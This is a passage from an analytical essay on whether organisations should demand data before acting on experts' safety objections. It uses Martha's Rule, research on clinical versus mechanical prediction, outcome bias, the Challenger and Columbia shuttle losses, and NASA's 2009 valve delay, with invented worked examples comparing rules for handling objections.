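Martha's Rule has generated few calls relative to hospital admissions. There were 1,180 calls in March 2026, in a health service that admits about 1.5 million patients a month. Healthcare Today's *Martha’s Rule to be rolled out to all A&Es* (2026) reports that monthly calls reached a record 1,678 in July, bringing the total to more than 19,000. A pilot in the emergency departments of seven hospital trusts produced 69 calls in about six months and needed no extra clinical staff. The NHS now plans to extend the scheme to every emergency department by March 2028.

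Nobody has counted the patients who got worse without anyone calling, so the sensitivity of the scheme is unknown. Nor has anyone compared these patients with similar ones in hospitals without the rule, so we can't tell from the figures how many of the transfers would have happened anyway, or how many lives the calls saved. A three-year national evaluation, which began in July 2026, may answer some of these questions. Access is also uneven. In a survey of 2,047 people in September 2025, only 32 per cent had heard of the rule, and people with more education were four times as likely to know about it. Similarly, some staff on the Mars project did not understand the reporting procedure available to its navigators.

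### Where formulas win

The medical studies mostly tested whether a feeling carries any information. Other research compares how well people and formulas use the same information, and people do worse.

Researchers call a prediction "clinical" when a person makes it by weighing the facts in their head, whether or not that person is a clinician. A "mechanical" prediction comes from an equation or a fixed rule. For example, a psychiatrist might read a patient's file and judge whether the patient will relapse, while an equation gives each item in the file a set weight and adds them up. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined studies comparing the two methods on human health and behaviour. Mechanical predictions were about 10 per cent more accurate on average, and substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, depending on the method of analysis.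 An earlier survey of 136 studies, Grove and Meehl's *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, concluded that the mechanical method is almost always equal or superior.

This is strong evidence against letting an expert's overall impression replace a formula that already uses the relevant facts, but weaker evidence against experts who notice facts the formula lacks. Reviews in this field have found that people are good at gathering information but less good at combining it. Boisjoly's photographs of black grease and a parent's remark that a child has never been like this before both add to the data. Van den Bruel and Thompson's rule fits these findings, since the doctor supplies the gut feeling and the rule determines what to do with it.

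Experts who overrule a formula often say they have information that the formula doesn't use. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) tested that claim at 15 firms that introduced a job test for applicants to low-skilled service work but still let managers hire people the test ranked lower. Among managers with similar groups of applicants, those who appeared to make more exceptions to its ranking had worse hires on average. The researchers concluded that many exceptions came from bias or error.

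Hiring managers may be poor judges for reasons that don't apply to engineers, such as liking an applicant's manner or needing to fill a job quickly. Still, the study is a reason not to conclude from Challenger that experience should always be able to overrule a test. The managers presumably also believed they saw something the score didn't reflect.

### Who overrides, and in which direction

A few experts may be very good even if the average expert is not. The economists Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied judges who decided whether to release defendants on bail and could override an algorithm's recommendation. Most judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, but a minority did better. The better judges seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm did not have.

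If engineers and software testers differ as much as judges do, knowing whose doubts have been right before would be more useful than asking whether to trust experts as a group. Organisations rarely record this.

The direction of the override may matter too. Fildes and colleagues (2009) studied companies where planners adjusted a computer's demand forecasts by hand. Downward adjustments improved the forecasts more than upward ones did. Optimism is a likely explanation. Planners hope their company's products will sell, so they may raise a forecast on little more than that hope, but they probably need a reason to lower it.

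The pattern that Fildes and colleagues found in sales planners' judgements may also hold for safety decisions, although nobody has tested it there. Calvin Schomburg's reassurance about the foam on Columbia was welcome, while the warning from Thiokol's engineers put them in conflict with a customer. By that pattern, the unwelcome warning deserved more trust than the welcome reassurance. But sales planning is very different from judging heat shields, and some people raise doubts because they enjoy being the sceptic.

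### From the ward to the launch pad

None of these studies looked at a decision like the launch of Challenger. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, two psychologists who began with opposite views of expert intuition, agreed in 2009 that it is reliable only where there are regular cues and people have had long practice with prompt feedback. Romero-Brufau and colleagues point out that nurses meet these conditions, because they watch many patients closely and soon learn what happened to them. Engineers who warn of a catastrophe may not have had such practice, since they may never have seen one.

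Engineers do get feedback on smaller things, however. Boisjoly had inspected boosters after earlier flights and knew what a used joint normally looked like. OpenAI's testers had spent many hours with previous models. Van den Bruel and colleagues cite research suggesting that a doctor's gut feeling depends above all on knowing what is normal, and much less on knowing the dangerous disease. If that is true outside medicine, an expert's sense that something is abnormal may be fairly reliable even when the expert can't predict what the abnormality will lead to. Boisjoly's "away from goodness" and the film engineers' surprise at the foam strike on Columbia were both judgments that something was abnormal. Rockwell's engineers had never seen a launch with so much ice on the pad, so they had no normal case to compare it with.

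Formulas also lose their advantage in new conditions. The equations that beat clinicians worked because researchers could fit them to many past cases with known results. Neither Crater nor the tests on cut O-rings had such a record for the conditions in question, so the findings of Grove and colleagues do not support relying on either. A formula will return an answer for any inputs unless someone has set limits on its use. An expert may notice that conditions have changed, but may also be uneasy about anything new.

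Managers also hear doubts differently from the way these studies collected them. The Flemish doctors recorded a feeling about every child, without risking embarrassment, whereas Rocha, at NASA, wrote an angry e-mail and did not send it. Managers hear only the doubts that people voice despite the fear of looking foolish, which might be only the strongest doubts or only those of the most stubborn people. Calls under Martha's Rule are a closer parallel, because people ring only when they are worried enough to go over someone's head. Judging by those calls, trained staff who do so are right more often than not. But a patient's condition can usually be checked within the hour, unlike the risk of a launch.

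The usual response to a worried doctor or nurse is a second look. For children who prompt a gut feeling, Van den Bruel and colleagues proposed a full examination, advice from a more experienced colleague, and careful instructions to the parents about what to watch for. They did not recommend sending every such child to hospital, which they feared could overwhelm emergency departments. Their results therefore support requests like the one for pictures of Columbia's wing much better than they support a demand to ground the shuttle until spring.

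An aerospace agency could gather its own evidence without waiting for accidents. Before each flight, engineers could score how worried they were about each component, and inspectors could compare the scores with the damage they found afterwards. NASA recovered the boosters from 23 shuttle missions before Challenger, enough to start such a record for the O-rings.

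## Does a demand for justification screen out correct concerns?

Critics of justification requirements usually argue in four steps:

1. Experts sometimes sense a real danger before anyone can measure it.
2. A justification requirement discards any concern that its owner cannot support in time.
3. So the requirement discards some correct concerns.
4. So organisations should relax it.

Step 3, the weak claim, follows from steps 1 and 2. Step 4 does not follow from step 3, because a rule that screens out some correct concerns may still be worth having if it also screens out many mistaken ones. To establish step 4, critics need either the strong claim, that the requirement screens out a larger share of correct concerns than of mistaken ones, or an estimate of the harm each kind of error does.

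### Warnings that look better afterwards

Step 1 holds, within limits. Boisjoly suspected the cold before anyone could say at what temperature a joint would fail, and some Flemish doctors had a gut feeling that something was wrong with children whose illness they had judged not to be serious. But the seven cases make such foresight look more common and more precise than it is, because investigators look for the person who objected and readers of their reports already know the outcome.

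Knowing how a decision turned out changes how people judge it. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, described medical decisions and gambles to people, along with their results. Participants knew everything the decision-maker had known, yet they rated the same decision higher when the result was good. The first of the five experiments had only 20 participants, so Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated it with 692.

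Each participant read about a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 per cent of patients die from it. Either the man or his doctor decided to go ahead, and the operation either succeeded or failed. The decision was reasonable in every version. If the extra years apply to patients who survive, he could expect 13.8 more years with the operation and 10 without it. Yet participants who read that the operation succeeded rated the decision between 0.77 and 1.1 standard deviations higher than those who read that it failed, a large difference. Even participants who said that outcomes should not count showed a gap of 0.64 standard deviations, though that estimate is rough.

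The loss of Challenger does not make the argument for the 53°F limit any stronger than it was on the evening of the call. Richard Feynman had compared shuttle launches to Russian roulette, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board noted that a player knows death may be imminent, whereas NASA's staff had judged one launch at a time, and each decision had seemed correct. Hindsight bias, the tendency to think afterwards that one could have foreseen the result, adds to the distortion. Blank, Diedenhofen and Musch, in *Looking back on the London Olympics*, found that it acts independently of outcome bias.

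### What happens to a concern without data

Step 2 describes how concerns are filtered out at the decision meeting, but they may disappear long before that. In *Implicit Voice Theories*, Detert and Edmondson (2011) studied employees' taken-for-granted beliefs about when speaking up is risky or inappropriate. Their interviews at a large corporation suggested that such beliefs made people reluctant to offer even helpful suggestions. According to a summary by Agility Visual, one of the five beliefs they identified is that a person needs solid data or solutions before speaking up. Employees who believe this hold back concerns they can't support, so colleagues have no chance to supply the missing data. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board saw something similar at NASA, where people of lower standing found the demand for data "stringent and inhibiting" and kept warnings to themselves.

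In other cases a demand for data doesn't discard the concern, because it can lead people to produce the data. Whether it does depends largely on the guidance and time they are given. Columbia's managers never told the engineers how to demonstrate a "mandatory need", and Thiokol's engineers had less than an hour to assemble their charts. The Mars navigators could have met almost any reasonable demand within days. The same written rule can therefore screen out most correct concerns in one organisation and few in another.

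### A thousand decisions

In an invented example that illustrates the size of these losses, an organisation makes 1,000 decisions, 20 of which hide a disaster. That rate is close to the shuttle's two losses in 135 missions. Experts object to 12 of those 20 decisions and to 98 of the 980 safe ones, so 12 of their 110 objections, or 11 per cent, are right. The Flemish doctors' gut feelings were right about as often, and they also picked up roughly 60 per cent of the real dangers.

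Suppose the organisation acts only on objections that come with data, and that 25 per cent of correct objectors and 5 per cent of mistaken ones can supply it.

| | Stop for every objection | Stop only for objections with data |
|---|---|---|
| Disasters stopped | 12 | 3 |
| Needless delays | 98 | 5 |
| Share of heeded objections that are right | 11% | 38% |

The requirement clearly favours correct concerns, since people who are right are five times as likely to get through. It still loses nine of the twelve. Stopping for every objection would prevent those nine disasters at the cost of about 93 more needless delays:

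(98 × 0.95) / (12 × 0.75) = 93.1 / 9 ≈ 10.3

Acting on every concern is therefore worthwhile only if a disaster is more than about ten times as bad as a delay. Few people would hesitate to accept ten delays to prevent a disaster on a launch with a crew aboard, but they might reasonably hesitate to do so for a chatbot update.

The number of needless delays per disaster prevented depends heavily on the base rate of disasters. If only 2 of the 1,000 decisions hid a disaster and experts were otherwise just as perceptive, preventing each extra disaster would mean about 105 needless delays. An organisation whose decisions are nearly always safe therefore has a much better reason to be strict about justification.

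The same figures show how much a lack of data should weaken an objection. Before anyone objects, the chance that a decision will lead to disaster is 2 per cent. An objection raises it to 11 per cent. Learning that the objector has no data lowers it only to 9 per cent, because 9 of the 102 objections without data are correct. Lack of data is weak evidence against an objection because most people who object correctly have no data either. A manager who hears "I can't quantify it" and carries on as if nobody had objected underestimates the risk by a factor of more than four.

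Inquiry reports give another misleading number because they cover only disasters. Investigators who studied all 20 disasters would find that someone had objected in 12 of them, and might conclude that experts usually know when a disaster is coming. That is true of these 20 cases, but a manager who has just heard an objection needs to know how often objections are right, which is still one in nine.

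### When the strong claim is true

With those pass rates, the strong claim is false. It would be true if correct objectors passed less often than mistaken ones, which can happen even though a real danger is usually easier to document than an imaginary one.

Organisations tend to fix the dangers they can measure. The disasters still waiting may therefore come mostly from new hazards, for which nobody has past data. Mistaken objections may more often concern familiar parts with long records, where someone who searches for an alarming figure can usually find one. Suppose the 110 objections divide like this:

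| | Correct objections | With data | Mistaken objections | With data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar hazards | 2 | 1 | 70 | 14 |
| New hazards | 10 | 0 | 28 | 0 |
| All | 12 | 1 (8%) | 98 | 14 (14%) |

The requirement works as intended for objections about familiar hazards, passing half of the correct ones and a fifth of the mistaken ones. It passes none of the objections about new hazards. Across both groups, mistaken objections pass at almost twice the rate of correct ones, and only one of the fifteen that pass is correct, compared with one in nine of all objections. A rule can therefore be sensible for every hazard with a record and still be harmful overall.

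The result is fragile. If experts are uneasy about most new things, so that 60 of the 98 mistaken objections concern new hazards, the share of mistaken objectors who have data falls to just under 8 per cent, and the strong claim is again false, though only narrowly.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that too high a standard of evidence leads policymakers to systematically neglect certain risks, because some harms are difficult to study in a laboratory and others have no precedent. Its example of a misleading precedent is the orbiter Challenger, which had flown nine times without disaster. It says this record led engineers to neglect warnings, but it was the engineers who gave the warning the night before the launch. The paper correctly describes how new hazards get neglected, but it doesn't count the mistaken warnings about AI that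 the same standard has kept out, and probably nobody could.

The seven cases only partly fit the mechanism. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board pointed out that the cold in 1986 and the foam strike in 2003 were both outside NASA's experience, and that managers ignored this fact, which needed no further measurement. But the Mars navigators, the FAA's engineer in Seattle and OpenAI's testers either had figures or could have got them quickly. The cases offer little evidence about mistaken objectors beyond Camarda, who had far longer than Boisjoly to assemble measurements and whose prediction that the new re-entry path would do little held up poorly. Comparing these two objectors cannot settle a question about rates. The strong claim is plausible for unprecedented hazards but unproven in general.

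### The case for keeping the requirement

Having to give reasons improves many concerns and weeds out some bad ones. It also gives colleagues something specific to examine, which they don't have when an objector expresses only unease. The engineers' case for a 53°F minimum had real weaknesses, and people on the call found them within minutes. An objector who has to write down what could fail, and how, may discover that the worry was about something else.

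That defence assumes that everyone has to give reasons, but in the shuttle cases only one side had to. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board asked readers to imagine the difference if a single manager had said, "Prove to me that Columbia has not been harmed." Requiring reasons for Schomburg's reassurance as well as Rocha's alarm would have exposed weak reasoning on both sides.

If anyone can veto a project by expressing a doubt, more people will express doubts, some because they dislike the project or its manager. If easy vetoes raise the share of safe decisions that draw objections from 10 to 30 per cent in the example, only 4 per cent of objections are right, and there are about 31 needless delays for each extra disaster prevented, three times as many as before. Delays can also be dangerous. Hoffman (2013), in *Good Team Design*, an account of a shuttle readiness review, notes that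 postponing a launch to reduce one risk creates additional risk on the International Space Station, which depended on the shuttle for parts.

The argument about vetoes is a good reason not to let every doubt stop a project, but it doesn't apply to running a test in response to a doubt.

Finally, a written justification leaves a record that others can check and successors can find. Over the years, the organisation can also learn whose doubts tend to be right. But a record need not contain a measurement. NASA now asks dissenters for a sound rationale, and the nurses at the Mayo Clinic recorded a single digit. Paperwork also does not guarantee that anyone takes responsibility. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board thought that NASA's readiness reviews, which every responsible party signed, in effect made nobody accountable.

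Some people who ask for more evidence do not want it. Casper and colleagues quote a cancer doctor who, speaking about tobacco in 1965, told the US Congress to "take no action unless it can be supported by reasonably positive evidence". Someone who sincerely wanted to know could have said the same thing. A fair way to tell the difference is to ask what the person is doing to get the evidence.

### A broken valve

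In early 2009 NASA put off a shuttle launch because its engineers could not calculate a risk, and then found a way to reduce the risk. On 14 November 2008, hydrogen flow from one of Endeavour's engines had risen unexpectedly during the climb to orbit. Three small valves, one for each engine, sent hydrogen gas back to the shuttle's fuel tank to maintain its pressure. Managers at first assumed that a wire had come loose. On 19 December an X-ray showed that a piece had broken off the poppet, the plug that moves up and down inside the valve.

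No valve had broken in flight in 27 years. *Transitioning from the Space Shuttle to Constellation* (Gerstenmaier, 2009), a lecture by the NASA official who had to approve the next launch, compared the loose fragment to a rifle bullet, because gas left the valve at about 1,000 feet per second. The fragment could pierce the pipe and let hydrogen escape. The next shuttle mission, Discovery's STS-119, used valves of the same design. NASA wanted it to launch by mid-March, before a Russian flight to the space station on the 26th. Only twelve certified valves existed, and the best inspection method could reveal the finest cracks only after engineers polished the poppet, which made the valve unfit to fly.

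*Getting to "Yes"* (Kohut and Cohen, 2013) describes the three readiness reviews that followed. At the 3 February review, the engineers said they could not estimate how likely another break was. Gerstenmaier listed what the teams needed to understand before a flight, and they began firing metal fragments through copies of the pipes.

The second review, on 20 February, lasted nearly fourteen hours, with more than a hundred people in the room. Results were still coming in, and one chart listed safety margins as "to be determined". During the meeting Gene Grush, an engineer who had set up some of the tests, took a phone call and then told everyone that one site had fired the wrong material, which was softer than the correct one. Towards the end Gerstenmaier described the risks a delay would create for the station. He then gave the groups forty minutes to confer and asked each for its verdict,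 and the engineering and safety organisations said no.

NASA's *2010 Year in Knowledge* (2013) gives the reason: "With no precise way of calculating the level of risk", nobody could justify launching. The lack of a precise risk figure counted against flying, the opposite of what Thiokol's engineers had experienced, and it did so again with Starliner in 2024.

The decision went against the chairman's own opinion. SpaceNews reported that Gerstenmaier told the press NASA needed a better understanding before flying and that "We were not driven by schedule pressure and did the right thing". Two months later, in the lecture, he said he had been ready to fly at the second review because he trusted the valves' long record and the existing inspections, but his team had talked him out of it.

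Engineers had dismissed eddy-current inspection, which detects cracks by the way they disturb small electric currents in the metal, because the probe was too big for the valve. Charles Bryson, at NASA's Marshall centre, then tried it anyway and got promising results, and a team at the Johnson centre had a better instrument, a bolt tester that cost roughly $20,000. The inspection did not require polishing the valves, and Gerstenmaier estimated that it saved about six months. It also revealed a crack in one of the three valves that he had been prepared to fly.

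At the third review, on 6 March, everyone agreed to launch. An unrelated leak delayed the launch by a few days, and Discovery took off on 15 March and returned safely.

Endeavour had survived a broken valve, and later analysis suggested that the shuttle could also have tolerated the kind of leak the tests had produced, so the cracked valve does not prove that the doubters had prevented a disaster. The safe flight does not mean that the delay was needless either, since Discovery flew with valves that had passed the new inspection. Refusing was still reasonable on the day. The engineers did not know how large a fragment might break off or how likely a break was, one set of tests was invalid, and the move from 22 February to 11 March delayed the launch by seventeen days.

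NASA's training publications present the episode as a success, but agencies like to tell such stories about themselves. Gerstenmaier's account deserves more trust because it includes his own misjudgement. The doubters also had advantages that Boisjoly lacked, including a broken valve that anyone could look at, about three weeks before the Russian flight closed the launch window, and about 1,000 people working on the problem at its peak.

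With the new inspection and all the test results, NASA eventually put the risk of losing the shuttle to this fault at 1 in 450, compared with 1 in 77 for a shuttle flight as a whole. Gerstenmaier warned his audience not to rely on the estimate, saying, "The absolute values do not mean anything." He said such figures help in comparing two versions of one system.

### Rules that ask less of the objector

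An organisation can keep most of the benefits of asking for reasons without leaving the objector to find all the evidence. We can compare two ways of doing this by extending the example of 1,000 decisions with more invented figures. In the first, the people who want to proceed must answer each objection. They can convincingly answer 80 per cent of the mistaken objections and, because persuasive people are sometimes wrong, 25 per cent of the correct ones. In the second, each objection triggers a short test that costs a tenth as much as a full delay, catches nine of the twelve real dangers and wrongly flags ten of the 98 safe decisions as dangerous.

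| Rule | Disasters stopped, out of 20 | Cost, in needless delays |
|---|---|---|
| Act only on objections with data | 3 | 5 |
| Those who want to proceed must answer the objection | 9 | 20 |
| Run a short test after each objection | 9 | 21, of which 11 are for testing |
| Stop for every objection | 12 | 98 |

Requiring the project's supporters to answer objections prevents six more disasters than requiring data from objectors, but causes about fifteen more delays. It is worthwhile if a disaster is more than two or three times as bad as a delay. Going further and stopping for every objection is worthwhile only if a disaster is more than about 26 times as bad as a delay. The eight disasters that nobody foresaw happen under every rule.

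**Requiring those who want to proceed to prove that it is safe** was NASA's official rule in 1986, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board wanted to restore it. The figures above make the rule look better than it may be, because they assume that people who want to proceed rarely talk their way past a correct objection. If they did so three times in four, the rule would stop only three disasters, the same number as the data requirement, with four times the delays. Thiokol's managers had such an answer ready in the O-rings' supposed three-to-one safety margin. Nobody can prove that a launch is completely safe, so the rule also needs a standard that people can meet. For STS-119, many on the review board wanted an upper limit on the size of a loose fragment, which was difficult to establish, but at least the engineers knew what to look for.

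When decision-makers **treat a concern as a reason to run a test**, the objector needs to give only enough detail to design one. This would have suited Columbia and GPT-4o, where a useful check would have taken days at most. OpenAI later promised to let qualitative signals block a launch, which goes further, but a tester with a faint doubt may find it easier to ask for a day of testing than for a block. Casper and colleagues similarly want governments to treat the lack of evidence about AI as a reason to act, beginning with rules that help people identify and study the risks. Asking for a test fails when none can finish in time, as with Starliner's thrusters, and someone must then decide without the answer.

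**Setting the bar by reversibility and cost** covers those cases. In the example, an objection without data implied a 9 per cent chance of disaster. Under the earlier rule, which weighs that probability against the cost of waiting, the objection would justify any delay that cost less than 9 per cent of what the disaster would. The rule also narrows the dispute over AI policy. In an article that Casper and colleagues criticise, Bommasani and others call for a high standard of evidence when a policy is "highly committal". That leaves room for a lower standard when a policy only requires companies to disclose what they know, and disclosure is mostly what Casper and colleagues want governments to stop postponing.

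The weakness of this last rule is that people estimate the downsides of waiting while they are impatient to go. Gerstenmaier was right that delaying STS-119 would add risk to the space station, and that this risk belonged in the calculation. But he raised it just before the vote, while chairing the meeting, and a few people there took it as pressure to approve the flight. He said in his lecture that he felt bad about it. If NASA had worked out beforehand how much risk each week of delay added to the station, he could have shown the figure on a chart that morning, and the engineers could have questioned it like any other.
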